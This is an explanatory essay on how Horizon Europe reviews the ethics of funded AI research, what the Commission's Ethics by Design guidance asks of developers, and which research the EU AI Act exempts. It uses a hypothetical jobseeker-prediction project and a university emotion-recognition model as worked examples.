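# Horizon Europe's ethics appraisal and the AI Act's research exemption

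## How does the EU review the ethics of the AI research it funds?

Horizon Europe, the European Union's research funding programme for 2021 to 2027, supports work in fields from medicine to space technology. Experts must examine the ethics of a project before its grant is signed. The whole review, from the form that applicants fill in to the checks during the project, is called ethics appraisal.

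The ethics appraisal is a condition of Horizon Europe funding, so it binds only those who accept the money. It does not apply to a model developed without that funding by a frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is a market law. It binds those who sell AI systems or general-purpose AI models in the EU, or put them to use there, whoever paid for the work, though it exempts scientific research and most development before release.

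### What applicants must declare

The legal basis for the review is Articles 18 and 19 of Regulation 2021/695, in its consolidated version (European Union, 2025). Article 18 lists research that the programme will not pay for: human cloning for reproduction, heritable changes to the human genome, and the creation of human embryos solely for research or to obtain stem cells. No kind of AI research is on that list. The article also bars funding for research that every Member State prohibits, and for research in a Member State whose own law forbids it. Under Article 19, funded projects must comply with ethical principles and with EU, national and international law, and applicants must describe "all the foreseeable ethics issues" in the aims, methods and likely impact of their work.

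Suppose a Spanish university, a Polish software firm and a Dutch public employment service want to build a system that predicts which jobseekers will still be out of work in a year. Caseworkers would use the prediction to decide who gets training. The partners start with the ethics issues table, a set of yes-or-no questions in nine categories that include personal data, animals and work outside the EU. AI became a separate category only with Horizon Europe.

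The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), which applicants still use, contains five questions about AI for Horizon Europe proposals. Applicants must provide more information for each question they answer with "yes".

| Question about the AI | What applicants must supply after a "yes" |
|---|---|
| Does the project develop, deploy or use AI? | How users will learn that they are dealing with AI, and what its limits and risks are; steps against bias; protection of fundamental rights; ethics risks and how the team will reduce them |
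| Could it stigmatise people or discriminate against them? | Measures to avoid bias, discrimination and stigma |
| Does it interact with, replace or influence human decision-making? | How humans will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of the decision; how affected people will know of the AI's role |
| Could it harm society or the environment, through its intended use or a plausible alternative one? | Why the project needs this technology; a risk assessment and safeguards up to and after deployment; in serious or complex cases, an algorithmic impact or human rights assessment |
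| Does it raise any other ethical issue, such as covert or deceptive AI? | How the team will deal with the issue; a detailed risk assessment and a plan to reduce the risks |

For our jobseeker project, the answer to the first four questions is "yes". It sorts people, steers officials' decisions, and could do harm in the labour market, which the Commission lists as an example of an area of social impact. All of these questions concern what a system may do to people and their surroundings. None covers how capable the underlying model is, how much computing power its training took, or whether the developers could lose control of it. A team worried about such things would have to raise them under the last question.

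Applicants who answer "yes" to any question in the table must write an ethics self-assessment. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026), written for the university's own researchers, gives a limit of 5,000 characters for each of the two sections, with an annex for anything that does not fit. If the team cannot yet identify the risks of its AI, it may describe how it will detect and handle them later. This is realistic for research, where nobody fully knows at the outset what the system will do, but it means reviewers must assess what the team says it will do about risks not yet identified. The team can also follow Ethics by Design, a method for turning ethical principles into tasks at each stage of development, although the European Commission's *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) creates no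 new obligations for researchers.

The self-assessment becomes part of the grant agreement, so the Commission can later hold the partners to what they wrote. If the Dutch employment service has promised that a caseworker will make the final decision on every jobseeker, it is now contractually bound to keep that promise.

The Commission's guide calls an AI system "inherently problematic" if it risks manipulating or deceiving people, reducing their power over their own lives, or damaging public institutions, for example by spreading misinformation. The March 2021 version also said that such designs "could not be funded", but the Commission removed those words four months later. The guide still cautions applicants about these designs, but any refusal has to come from the experts who read the proposal.

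### Screening by two experts

Scientific evaluators see the proposal first. They must judge whether the proposed AI is technically robust, according to *Horizon Europe Research Ethics*, a presentation Karatzas gave as head of the Commission's research ethics and integrity sector. Robustness covers accuracy, reliability, reproducibility, security against attack and a plan for when the system fails. The evaluators' judgement counts towards the proposal's score for excellence, and the ethics experts take it into account afterwards.

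Only shortlisted proposals go on to ethics screening. The Commission can first run a pre-screening, in which at least two evaluators, who may be its own staff, clear proposals that raise no ethics issues. Two outside ethics experts screen the rest, except for proposals involving human embryos or embryonic stem cells, which go straight to the fuller review.

The two experts read the whole proposal and decide whether it raises "serious or complex" issues, the phrase in Article 19 on which the rest of the procedure turns. The European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022), a set of training slides for these experts, contains the criteria. Research may qualify because it could violate fundamental rights, cause significant harm, or touch a matter on which scientists and ethicists widely disagree. Grave doubts about the team's ability to contain the risks are enough too, as is a serious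 lack of awareness of the ethical problems. For AI the slides give three examples:

- surveillance technology that is not necessary or proportionate in a democratic society, for instance because it is indiscriminate or lacks safeguards;
- social scoring, or automated profiling of behaviour or psychology that yields probabilistic judgements about people and could violate their dignity or lead to stigma or discrimination;
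- systems that could have significant negative effects on society or the environment, including effects on democracy, the media, the labour market or education, through intended or plausible alternative uses.

The jobseeker system looks a lot like the second example. It uses data on a named person's past to produce a probability about them, and a low score could affect how the employment office treats that person for months. But according to the training slides, the experts should still judge case by case. Where an issue is moderately serious, they should consider how well the applicants have dealt with it. An independent adviser or a later check is enough if the applicants have dealt with it well; otherwise, the proposal goes to a full ethics assessment.

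The screening can end in clearance, in conditional clearance with an adviser or a later check, or in referral to the assessment. The two experts cannot write detailed requirements into the grant, as they could under Horizon 2020, the programme that ran from 2014 to 2020. The European Commission's *The Ethics Appraisal Scheme in Horizon Europe* (2021) presents the change as a move to a "risk-based and trust-based approach", in which the experts flag the ordinary issues and the researchers deal with them under national and European law.

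This arrangement relies heavily on local ethics committees and data protection authorities. Where the law requires their approval, a team must obtain it before the relevant work begins. Medical research has had ethics committees for decades, so a hospital benefits more from this arrangement than a computer science department with no experienced committee nearby. Karatzas listed the committees' workload among the system's challenges and, in a section on who was ready for the ethics of AI, noted that new committees might be needed.

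### Assessment by a panel

If the screeners refer the jobseeker system, a larger panel takes over. It has at least four outside experts, one of whom acts as rapporteur, according to *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026), the Commission's most recent account of the stages. In 2021 the Commission's figure was five. The panel works through the full ethics issues table, verifies which issues apply, and sets requirements for any that the applicants have not dealt with satisfactorily.

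The panel may require a change to the grant agreement before signature, such as a new method or a better justification. It may also require a deliverable, a document that the team must hand over during the project. The Commission's 2021 slides include an example that would suit our proposal. The applicants must clarify whether vulnerable people will take part, and must add measures to protect them from stigma to the grant agreement before signing. The EU normally allows eight months from the submission of proposals to the signing of grants, but it may exceed that limit when a proposal goes to assessment.

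The panel can clear the proposal, clear it on conditions, or ask for more information if the applicants can easily supply it, but it cannot reject the proposal at this stage. Fernandez-Ranada describes a second assessment for exceptional cases in which the panel cannot find a suitable list of requirements. The experts may declare a proposal ethically unacceptable only after this second assessment, and Article 19 then requires the Commission to reject it. The procedure strongly favours fixing proposals over rejecting them. That seems right for most research, since a consent form or a data protection plan is easy to fix. It works less well when a project's basic aim is the problem, because added requirements would not change that aim.

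### Where the security risks go

According to Fernandez-Ranada, research that could assist criminals or terrorists, or contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, goes to a separate security screening, while the ethics experts review other kinds of misuse, such as surveillance tools that could curtail civil liberties. The security screening would therefore cover the danger that an AI model that designs proteins could help someone make a toxin.

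Article 20 of the Regulation sets out the security procedure in looser terms than the ethics procedure. Applicants supply a security self-assessment "where appropriate", and the same qualifier applies to the scrutiny of proposals by the Commission or the funding body. A project that fails the ethics requirements "shall be rejected or terminated", whereas one that breaks the security rules "may be". Karatzas notes that for dual-use items (goods and technology with both civil and military uses), the applicant's own declaration is sufficient and is not checked further during evaluation or grant management.

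This division means that Horizon Europe would split the review of a general-purpose AI model between two groups. The security reviewers consider whether research could help with weapons of mass destruction, which is among the dangers that frontier developers test for before they release a model. The ethics panel looks at bias, transparency and human oversight.

### Once the project is running

The ethics experts can require a project to appoint an independent ethics adviser, or a board of at least three people if the project is larger or more difficult. The adviser comes from outside the partners' institutions, counsels the team and reports to the Commission or its funding agency, but is not responsible for the project's compliance. An ethics mentor has a lighter role and may be a colleague from the same university. Mentors are usually unpaid and do not report to the Commission or the agency.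 The University of Ljubljana notes that the project's budget can cover the adviser's fee. The team therefore chooses and pays the person who reports on it, so conflict-of-interest rules are needed to protect the adviser's independence.

The Commission can also assess a project's ethics itself through a check, a review or an audit. In an ethics check, the project officer examines the documents, with expert help if needed. Experts may order a check in advance, or the project officer may start one later because the documents are poor, the adviser has reported problems, or the team has started something new. In an ethics review, a panel of up to five outside experts looks more deeply and may visit the partners. An audit is for a substantial breach of ethical principles, research integrity or the law. Any of these can lead to changes in the grant agreement and, in severe cases, to a smaller grant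 or none at all.

That last trigger matters for AI because a system can change a lot between the proposal and the prototype. If the Polish firm decided halfway through to add an analysis of jobseekers' social media posts, the partners would have to tell the Commission about any substantial new ethics issue and get new approvals where necessary. The Commission relies on them to report the change, unless an adviser notices it or it is found in a check first.

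### What the figures show

In its 2025 interim evaluation of Horizon Europe, the European Commission counted 14,969 funded projects that had completed ethics review by early January 2025. Reviewers cleared 90.6% of them without conditions and attached conditions to the other 1,406 (9.4%). Under Horizon 2020, 44% of projects were cleared without conditions and 55% received conditions.

The Commission treats the difference as a gain in simplicity for 46% of proposals, assuming that projects are about as ethically complex as before. That is probably a fair measure of paperwork, but it is weak evidence about ethics. The Commission had taken away the screeners' power to write requirements, so the number of requirements was bound to fall whether or not the projects had improved. The Commission acknowledges that it cannot assess the quality of the appraisals because "they are not monitored". It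 adds that it has noticed no increase in incidents, but that is weak reassurance when nobody monitors the appraisals.

These figures also exclude proposals that the experts turned down on ethical grounds, because they cover only projects that received money. Nor do they separate out AI projects. The Commission estimates that 12 to 17% of Horizon Europe projects use or develop AI. If that share holds for the reviewed projects, the experts have dealt with roughly 1,800 to 2,500 AI projects, but the totals do not show how many of those went before a full panel.

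### iBorderCtrl and the fight over its documents

A dispute arose when outsiders tried to see the ethics review of iBorderCtrl, a Horizon 2020 project that ran from 2016 to 2019 with about €4.5 million of EU money. Its partners built a prototype for checking travellers at the EU's external borders. Before the journey, a traveller would answer questions from an animated border guard on webcam, while software scored small facial movements for signs of lying.

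Critics objected that no sound science links such movements to deceit, and that errors would do most harm to people who already face suspicion at borders. The Commission replied that iBorderCtrl was a research project, that volunteers had consented to its tests, and that it was never meant to put a working system into service. This reasonably answers worries about the test subjects, but not the larger objection that public money should not go towards developing a lie detector for border guards.

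Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician who later sat in the European Parliament, asked for the project's documents in 2018, including its ethics reports. The Research Executive Agency (REA), which managed the grant for the Commission, withheld much of the material to protect the partners' commercial interests, and Breyer sued. On 15 December 2021, the General Court ruled partly in his favour in *Breyer v REA* (Case T-158/19). The court found that REA had failed to decide on his request for documents about the project's authorisation and had withheld passages that the commercial-interests exception did not cover.

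Breyer lost on the main point. The judges accepted that the public has an interest in debating whether such technology is desirable and should be publicly funded. But they thought the project's results, once published, could serve that debate, and they let REA keep the commercially sensitive parts secret. Breyer appealed in Case C-135/22 P, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023.

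A debate about whether to fund a project is most useful before the money is spent, but the results come out afterwards. Horizon Europe has not solved this problem. Under Article 19, the Commission must make its ethics procedures transparent, but their content stays confidential. The reviewers' criteria, however, are now public and more specific. A system that infers from a person's face how likely they are to be lying fits the Commission's example of automated psychological profiling fairly well, so a proposal like iBorderCtrl should reach a full panel today. It is much less certain that the panel would refuse it, because the procedure strongly favours setting conditions over refusal.

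### The next programme

Articles 18 and 19 govern projects under the current programme, which ends in 2027. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a successor for 2028 to 2034, also called Horizon Europe. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the Member States' governments, must both adopt the proposal before it can take effect, and the new ethics rules will depend on the text they agree on.

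The Commission's interim evaluation suggests some pressure on those rules. It found that the administrative burden on projects under way had not changed substantially since Horizon 2020, and it calls for further simplification. This meant general paperwork, such as cost reporting. But advisers' reports, ethics checks and reviews also take place while projects are under way, and because the screeners can no longer set requirements, much of the outside scrutiny of a cleared AI project happens during that phase.

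## What does the Ethics by Design guidance ask of AI developers?

Horizon Europe's screeners leave ordinary ethics issues to the researchers, so a lot depends on how a team builds its system. A panel of experts drafted guidance on this at the European Commission's request, and the Commission published it on 25 November 2021. Its two authors, Brandt Dainow and Philip Brey of the University of Twente, turned six ethical principles into 63 tasks for developers. Under Ethics by Design, a team should treat fairness or privacy as a requirement, as it does reliability, while the design can still change.

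### Where the method came from

The principles go back to an independent expert group that the Commission set up in June 2018. The group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI nine months later, as Smuha recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Many other bodies were writing similar guidelines, and two EU-funded research projects, SHERPA and SIENNA, tried to turn them into guidance programmers could use.

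The SHERPA project, which studied the ethics of AI and big data, wrote a first set of instructions for developers. The SIENNA project, which also covered genetics and human enhancement, then reworked them. *Multi-stakeholder Strategy and Practical Tools for Ethical AI and Robotics* (Resseguier, Brey and colleagues, 2021) reports that stakeholders had told SIENNA's researchers they wanted practical detail rather than more high-level documents on AI.

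SHERPA's *Ethics by Design*, a recommendation to the Commission, warned that people working on AI in EU programmes lacked ethical awareness and guidance, so the EU might fund harmful projects. It recommended guidelines, training and a rule that applicants must show evidence of ethical AI use. The Commission added questions about AI to its ethics form and published the guidelines, but left the method voluntary.

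### Six principles in five layers

Each principle comes with several requirements. The table gives one or two for each.

| Principle | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|
| Human agency | A system must not decide fundamental personal matters, such as those affecting someone's health or working life, without human oversight and a means of redress |
| Privacy and data governance | The team must collect no more personal data than it needs, and must protect the data against leaks |
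| Fairness | The proposal must explain how the team will make its data representative of the target population, or sufficiently neutral |
| Individual, social and environmental well-being | The team must assess systems for media, politics or online communities for possible harm to democracy and public debate |
| Transparency | Users must know that they are dealing with AI, and what its purpose, limits and risks are |
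| Accountability and oversight | The team must document how it will detect and stop undesirable effects, and keep them from happening again |

*Ethical aspects of AI* (Kritikos, 2023) lists the 2019 expert group's seven requirements. Only technical robustness and safety has no counterpart among the guidance's six principles, although parts of it appear under other principles, such as data security under privacy and workplace safety under well-being. The requirement may have been omitted because Horizon Europe's scientific evaluators judge robustness, but as a result the guidance contains little advice on how to make a system safe and reliable.

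Dainow and Brey arrange the method in five layers. The principles are at the top, followed by requirements and then guidelines, most of which are tasks for a particular point in development. The fourth layer is the team's own development method, such as Agile, in which programmers build in short cycles, or CRISP-DM, a standard sequence of steps for data mining, and the fifth is tools. For example, the principle of fairness leads to the requirement for representative data, which leads to the task of testing imported data for bias. A CRISP-DM team would do this when it prepares its data, perhaps using Datasheets for Datasets, a template for documenting where a dataset came from and what it contains.

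### The jobseeker system in six phases

The tasks belong to six phases, which a team maps onto its own method and may repeat or reorder. The partners in the jobseeker project could use them as follows.

Developers start by checking the project's aim against the six principles and consulting the people it would affect, here jobseekers and caseworkers. They also consider misuse, because a score meant for choosing who gets training could just as easily be used to choose whom to give up on. If the aim is fundamentally incompatible with the principles, the project should not proceed. This rule is stricter than the Commission's ethics panels usually are, but it is applied by the applicants themselves, who want the grant.

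In the second phase, the partners specify what the system needs and check whether their planned techniques are suitable. Some deep learning methods, for example, make decisions hard to explain. How much this matters depends on the system's effect on people. Dainow and Brey say that a system that approves personal loans must be able to explain every decision in readable form, while one that manages appointments needs less transparency because it affects people's lives less. The jobseeker system is much closer to the loan system, because a caseworker who refuses someone training should be able to say why. The guidance also recommends an ethical risk assessment at this point, and a plan that names who will carry out each task.

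In high-level design, which comes third, the partners plan a notice telling jobseekers that software has scored them, and a screen where the caseworker can see the reasons for a score and override it. The system must also record its decisions so that someone can review them later. Error logs need care too, since they may expose personal data when a bug occurs.

The fourth phase is data collection and preparation. The guidance asks developers to assume that all data is biased, skewed or incomplete until they have shown otherwise. One of its examples is employment patterns, which can reflect a society's prejudices. If Dutch employers have turned away applicants with foreign names, the records will show those applicants out of work for longer, and the model will learn to predict longer unemployment for people like them. Developers also should not use data about one group to represent another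 without good reason, so Spanish records would be a poor basis for scoring Dutch jobseekers.

In the fifth phase, detailed design and development, the partners build the working system. One task is to check the algorithm itself for bias, for example with a counterfactual test. They change a jobseeker's sex or nationality in the record, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the prediction changes. This catches direct use of the characteristic but can miss the use of a stand-in, such as a postcode. Another task is to protect data that the system infers as carefully as data that the team collected. Inferred data includes the prediction, which is new personal data about the jobseeker.

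Testing and evaluation come last. The partners should treat an ethical failure as seriously as a bug, so a system that predicts well but fails its ethical requirements is not finished. They also test whether people understand the system. If caseworkers read a 70% risk of long-term unemployment as a certainty, the partners have to change the display or the caseworkers' training.

Of the 63 tasks, 42 belong to the two design phases and only two concern setting objectives, so the method gives much more detail on how to build a system well than on whether to build it.

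### How binding is it?

Ethics by Design is voluntary, although the ethics appraisal is mandatory. According to its disclaimer, the guidance "does not constitute official EU guidance", and its introduction describes the approach as "not mandatory for Horizon Europe applicants and beneficiaries". Yet many of its requirements contain the word "MUST" in capitals. Some of these bind researchers because they repeat existing law, such as the duty to process personal data lawfully. The others apply only to researchers who choose to follow the approach.

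The wording is also uneven. A proposal "MUST" explain how its data will be representative, but the system only "should" avoid bias, and independent auditors only "should" be able to examine it. The privacy section still contains two reviewers' comments, one of which begins "Can we think of adding requirements on data trusts", so the choice between "MUST" and "should" may not always be deliberate.

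Ethics reviewers can still give the guidance weight in several ways. In its self-assessment guide, the European Commission tells applicants that Ethics by Design "will greatly facilitate your ethics compliance". The University of Ljubljana quotes a standard clause from every Ethics Summary Report, which gives the experts' findings on a proposal. The clause says that funded teams "must follow" the self-assessment guide on each ethics issue that applies to them. This makes the guide binding, but the guide only recommends Ethics by Design, so the clause does not make the 63 tasks mandatory.

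Reviewers can also check a team's plans against the tasks. If the jobseeker partners wrote only that they would "avoid bias", an expert could point to the tests in the guidance and ask why they planned none of them. Dainow and Brey seem to have expected this kind of use, since they write that where a team believes it cannot technically meet a requirement, the requirement's importance "will be a factor in determining approval". A team that promises in its self-assessment to use the method must do so.

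### Objections to the method

In 2023 Brey and Dainow replied to three criticisms of their approach, including that it fixes the values in advance. They answered that there is broad international agreement on its six values and that teams may add others, although Brey and Dainow have worked out tasks only for the six.

A second criticism is that developers who work through a list of principles may miss problems that are not on it. The authors reply that the guidance's tasks are enough for routine issues, such as algorithmic bias, and that an early ethical impact assessment, preferably with an ethicist, should find the special issues that arise in a particular project. But the guidance only recommends that assessment, and recommends an ethicist only "if available", so a team could skip the step meant to find those special issues.

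The third objection is that the method is too much work. Brey and Dainow reply that half a percent of a project lasting several person-years could amount to weeks, if not months. This is an overestimate, because a person-year has about 220 working days, and half a percent of that is roughly one day. A project would need about ten person-years for half a percent to equal two working weeks. They also argue that a team has to learn the method only once, which is a stronger reply.

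Brey and Dainow also concede that good design makes an ethical outcome more likely but cannot guarantee it, because people may use the system in ways that undo the designers' work. They acknowledge that the requirements are deliberately general, so each organisation has to decide what fairness means for its own product, and that the method places most of the responsibility on developers rather than on outsiders. For this reason, they see it as a complement to review by an ethics committee.

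The SIENNA report that contains the Ethics by Design method also has an annex arguing that ethics based on principles is too abstract to deal with deep social and political issues. With the jobseeker system, for example, the partners could complete all 63 tasks without settling whether an employment service should use predictions to ration training.

AIOLIA, another EU-funded project, provides more recent evidence. Its entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, is titled *Actionable guidelines for AI ethics* and refers to "a gap" between ethical values and their practical implementation, much the same gap that SIENNA's researchers set out to close. Bayerl, Lawlor and colleagues (2026) worked with companies and researchers on six uses of AI and collected 175 practical measures in *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition*. They compared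 the results with a checklist based on the 2019 guidelines, so they did not test the 2021 method itself.

The concerns that practitioners raised matched the established principles well, which supports Brey and Dainow's claim of consensus. But the principles did not fit a fixed hierarchy. Transparency was a separate principle in some cases and part of avoiding bias in another, while accuracy came under both human oversight and the avoidance of harm. Bayerl and colleagues call a tidy framework of principles "an illusion". One participating team also warned that professionals can become "passive validators" of an AI's decisions, which would make the override button in the jobseeker system of little use.

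### Evidence of use

In October 2023, FFG, Austria's research promotion agency, published slides on the ethics appraisal that list helping researchers to adopt ethics by design among the appraisal's goals. Outside Horizon Europe, AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) uses a definition in line with the Commission's for its own process.

Eurostars, a scheme for innovative small firms that Horizon Europe co-funds, goes further by requiring applicants to use an "ethics-by-design" approach to identify ethics issues, according to Eureka's *How to complete your Eurostars ethics self-assessment*. In practice, applicants answer a question about ethical and legal issues and fill in a table, which is far less than the full method's 63 tasks. A funder can therefore require "ethics by design" and mean little more than thinking about ethics early. This evidence doesn't show how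 many projects follow the full method or whether it improves their systems.

### General-purpose models

Dainow and Brey completed the guidance a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It does not mention general-purpose AI models, dangerous capabilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon, or the loss of human control over an AI system. Its closest provisions are the tasks on misuse and human oversight, and a rule that systems that respond to voice commands and could cause physical harm must have a spoken "emergency stop". No task deals with a system that might not obey that command.

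The method would also be hard to apply to a general-purpose model. It starts from a system's purpose and sets stricter requirements for systems that affect people more. But the same model might approve loans in one product and manage appointments in another, so its developer could not tell at the outset which standard of transparency applies.

A funded team that builds on such a model would need to follow the part of the guidance on acquiring AI. Under that part, an organisation is responsible for the ethical state of any system it uses, even if someone else built it. The team should ask the supplier to explain its ethical oversight and show samples of its documentation. The Polish firm could ask OpenAI or Anthropic for this if it used one of their models, but the guidance gives it no way to make them answer.

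### Has the Commission revised it?

The Commission was still publishing Version 1.0 in October 2025. Kritikos, an official in its research ethics sector, had announced four further guidance notes in March 2023, on bias and fairness, explainable AI, ethics audits and checks, and the project lifecycle. Three years later, Fernandez-Ranada was still teaching from the 2021 text, in a presentation that included the counterfactual test as an example. The next slide has only the heading "Artificial intelligence" and the words "Coming up", which may refer to new guidance or just mean that the slide was not ready.

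The Commission updated its guidelines on generative AI in research more recently, on 8 May 2026, as ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines* (2026) reports. They cover how scientists should use such tools in their work, so they do not replace the Ethics by Design guidance for people who build AI.

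## Which AI research does the AI Act exempt?

A laboratory that takes no Horizon Europe money avoids the ethics appraisal, but it may still have to comply with the AI Act. Two exemptions keep most research outside the Act: the scientific-purpose exemption in Article 2(6), which depends on what the AI is for, and the pre-market exemption in Article 2(8), which depends on how far the work has got. The table uses the current wording from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

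| | Scientific-purpose exemption | Pre-market exemption |
|---|---|---|
| What is exempt | AI systems and models, and their output | Research, testing and development activities |
| Condition | The developer built the AI, and put it into service, solely for scientific research and development | Nobody has yet placed the AI on the market or put it into service |
| May the developer plan to sell the AI? | No | Yes |
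| May the AI be in regular use? | Yes, for research | No |
| Testing in real-world conditions | Not mentioned | Not exempt |

Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, apply Article 2(6) to medical cases. A university that builds a system to analyse cancer images and uses it only in the laboratory is exempt. A hospital that builds a tool for diagnosing lung cancer and adopts it in routine care is not. A university that buys a company's diagnostic tool and uses it only for research is not exempt either, because the company built it for another purpose. The hardest case is a melanoma detector that its developers first intended for patients but decided midway to finish for research only. Meszaros and colleagues consider it unclear whether this system is exempt, because nothing in the Act specifies whether research must be the sole purpose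 from the start.

The Act also does not define "scientific research and development". According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), lawmakers contrasted it with "product-oriented" research but did not define that either. The same paper raises a question about the phrase "AI systems or AI models". Suppose a psychology department builds a tool solely for its own scientific experiments, using a commercial general-purpose model developed with other customers in mind. The "or" suggests that the tool could be exempt even though the model is not.

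### Where the exemptions end

Placing on the market means making an AI system or general-purpose AI model available in the EU for the first time. Article 3(10) defines making available as supply for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use in the EU for its intended purpose, whether the user is a customer or the provider itself. The provider sets that purpose in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. A hospital that starts diagnosing patients with its own software has therefore put it into service, even without selling it.

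That second definition covers only systems, but Article 3(63) has a separate carve-out for general-purpose AI models. As Wernick and Meding (2026) explain in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, a model used for research, development or prototyping before its developer places it on the market falls outside the definition of a general-purpose AI model. The duties on providers of such models therefore don't apply yet. Only placing the model on the market ends the carve-out, which matters for frontier developers that use their models internally before release.

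Wernick and Meding think that general-purpose models have only these separate exemptions and cannot rely on Article 2(6) or 2(8). The wording gives their view little support, because both paragraphs cover "AI models" without excluding any kind.

### What Recital 25 adds

According to Recital 25 (as reproduced in the AI Act Explorer), one of the numbered explanations at the front of the AI Act, the exemptions exist because the Act should support innovation, respect the freedom of science and not undermine research. Under the same recital, a product that results from research must still comply with the Act when it is released. The Act also covers AI systems that scientists use in their work but that were not built solely for science.

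The recital ends by saying that all research and development should follow "recognised ethical and professional standards for scientific research" and comply with EU law. This creates no duty of ethics review, because recitals guide the interpretation of the articles but are not binding, and this one specifies no reviewer, procedure or penalty. Article 2(8) makes compliance with EU law compulsory, but the ethical standards appear only in the recital. Ethics experts can hold up a Horizon Europe grant, whereas a privately funded team needs ethics review only if another law, a journal or its own institution requires it.

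### How the exemptions entered the law

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no research exemption. Wernick and Meding report that the proposal's impact assessment did not examine the effect on academic research, and legal scholars soon criticised the omission.

The Council's negotiating position of December 2022 exempted AI systems built and put into service solely for scientific research, in nearly the same words as today's Article 2(6). In June 2023, the European Parliament instead exempted research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. It also wanted the Commission to be able to adopt further rules against abuse of the exemption. The 2024 text combines the Council's exemption, based on purpose, with the Parliament's, based on timing, but leaves out the Commission's power to act against abuse.

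### Testing outside the laboratory

Article 3(57) of the AI Act, which is still in force, defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements (Osborne Clarke, *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, 2026). If the developer follows the rules, such a test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service.

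High-risk systems are the ones the Act regulates most strictly among those it allows. A developer can test them in a regulatory sandbox, which is a trial scheme supervised by an authority, or outside one under Article 60. To test under Article 60, the developer needs a testing plan and approval from the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices AI products. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval.

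Participants must generally give informed consent under Article 61. They have to know what the test involves before they agree, and they can withdraw later without giving a reason.

Article 60 leaves in place any ethical review that EU or national law already requires, but adds none. A test on hospital patients will often need an ethics committee's approval under national rules. A test of recruitment software might need outside approval only from a product regulator.

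The line between laboratory development and real-world testing is not always clear. Meszaros and colleagues discuss a system that records consultations in a hospital room and sends the recordings to its developers, without showing the doctors any output. If the developers designed it for diagnosis, this may already be a test for its intended purpose, and the Act would apply. If they are only checking the hardware or the data connection, the work may still count as development. The Act doesn't define "real-world conditions", so developers have to infer the meaning from the rules on testing.

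### A university's emotion-recognition model

If a university team builds a system to infer patients' emotions from video of their faces, the system is an emotion recognition system under Article 3(39) because it infers emotions from biometric data. The Act treats most such systems as high-risk and bans them in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

The Act almost certainly does not apply to building the model. The pre-market exemption covers this work even if the university hopes to sell the result one day.

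The Act still does not apply when researchers test the system on recorded data. This is nearly as certain, because the test takes place in the laboratory. EU data protection law does apply, since recordings of recognisable people are personal data.

Publishing only the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, probably does not bring the university under the Act, because the high-risk rules apply to systems and this model is too specialised to be a general-purpose one. Wernick and Meding suggest this reading but warn that it offers limited certainty. If the team adds an online demo, the model becomes part of a system, and whether the Act applies depends on whether a university that gives away research software is engaged in commercial activity.

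Under the Commission's *Blue Guide*, its handbook on EU product rules, whether supply is commercial is judged case by case, using factors such as how regularly someone supplies goods and with what intentions. Wernick and Meding favour a broad reading of "commercial activity" that would include universities. They argue that a narrow reading would exempt public bodies and defeat the Act's purpose. That argument goes too far, because a public body that uses its own system has put it into service, and the Act's definition of "putting into service" does not mention commercial activity. Their case for treating free academic releases as commercial is therefore weaker than they suggest, but no court has ruled on the matter.

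The other exemptions are little help for the team's demo. Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source systems, but not high-risk systems or those with transparency duties, such as emotion recognition systems. Article 2(6) mentions only putting into service. Meszaros and colleagues assume that it also covers AI placed on the market solely for research, but the text does not support this.

It is fairly certain that the AI Act applies when a team tests a tool in a clinic and doctors will use that tool. The team needs an approved plan and the patients' consent.

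A purely scientific study is harder to classify. Suppose the team only wants to learn whether facial expressions track depression. It could argue that it has put the system into service solely for scientific research, and the exclusion of real-world testing appears only in Article 2(8). That argument would be plausible if the team had no commercial plans, but hard to make if the team were already talking to a company.

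**Licensing the model to a company.** The Act applies once the company sells a system built on the model. If the company sells the system under its own name, it is the provider and has most of the duties. The university, which supplies the model, must agree in writing what information and technical help it will give. Clinics that use the system must tell people that they are exposed to emotion recognition, a duty that began on 2 August 2026 according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*.

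The licence also raises a question that Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) ask in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, which is whether a trained model must be checked for compliance all the way back to its origin. They consider this practically impossible. Recital 25 suggests a milder answer, since the resulting product is what has to comply. Even so, the provider of a high-risk system must document the system's data and design choices. If the university kept no such records during the exempt years, the company may be unable to reconstruct them.

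### Too generous or too narrow?

The legal scholar Liane Colonna raised the first objection in a 2023 chapter, *The AI Act's Research Exemption: A Mechanism for Regulatory Arbitrage?*, before the EU adopted the Act. Regulatory arbitrage here means arranging or labelling work to avoid stricter rules. Wernick and Meding cite Colonna on how hard it is to tell when research becomes product development, especially in partnerships with private companies, and on the danger that companies could use the exemptions to avoid their duties.

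Meszaros and colleagues apply this worry to medicine, where a company could present a commercial project as science to delay the cost of compliance. It would be hard to disprove that the company's original intention was scientific, and even honest researchers may not know whether their work will have a market. Meszaros and colleagues also describe ways a developer might gather real-world evidence while claiming to be in the laboratory, but they expect most of these to fail because the Act also covers foreign developers whose systems affect people in the EU.

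I think the danger of arbitrage is limited for products, because the exemption ends when they reach the market. The danger is greater for AI that influences people or decisions for a long time before anyone sells it.

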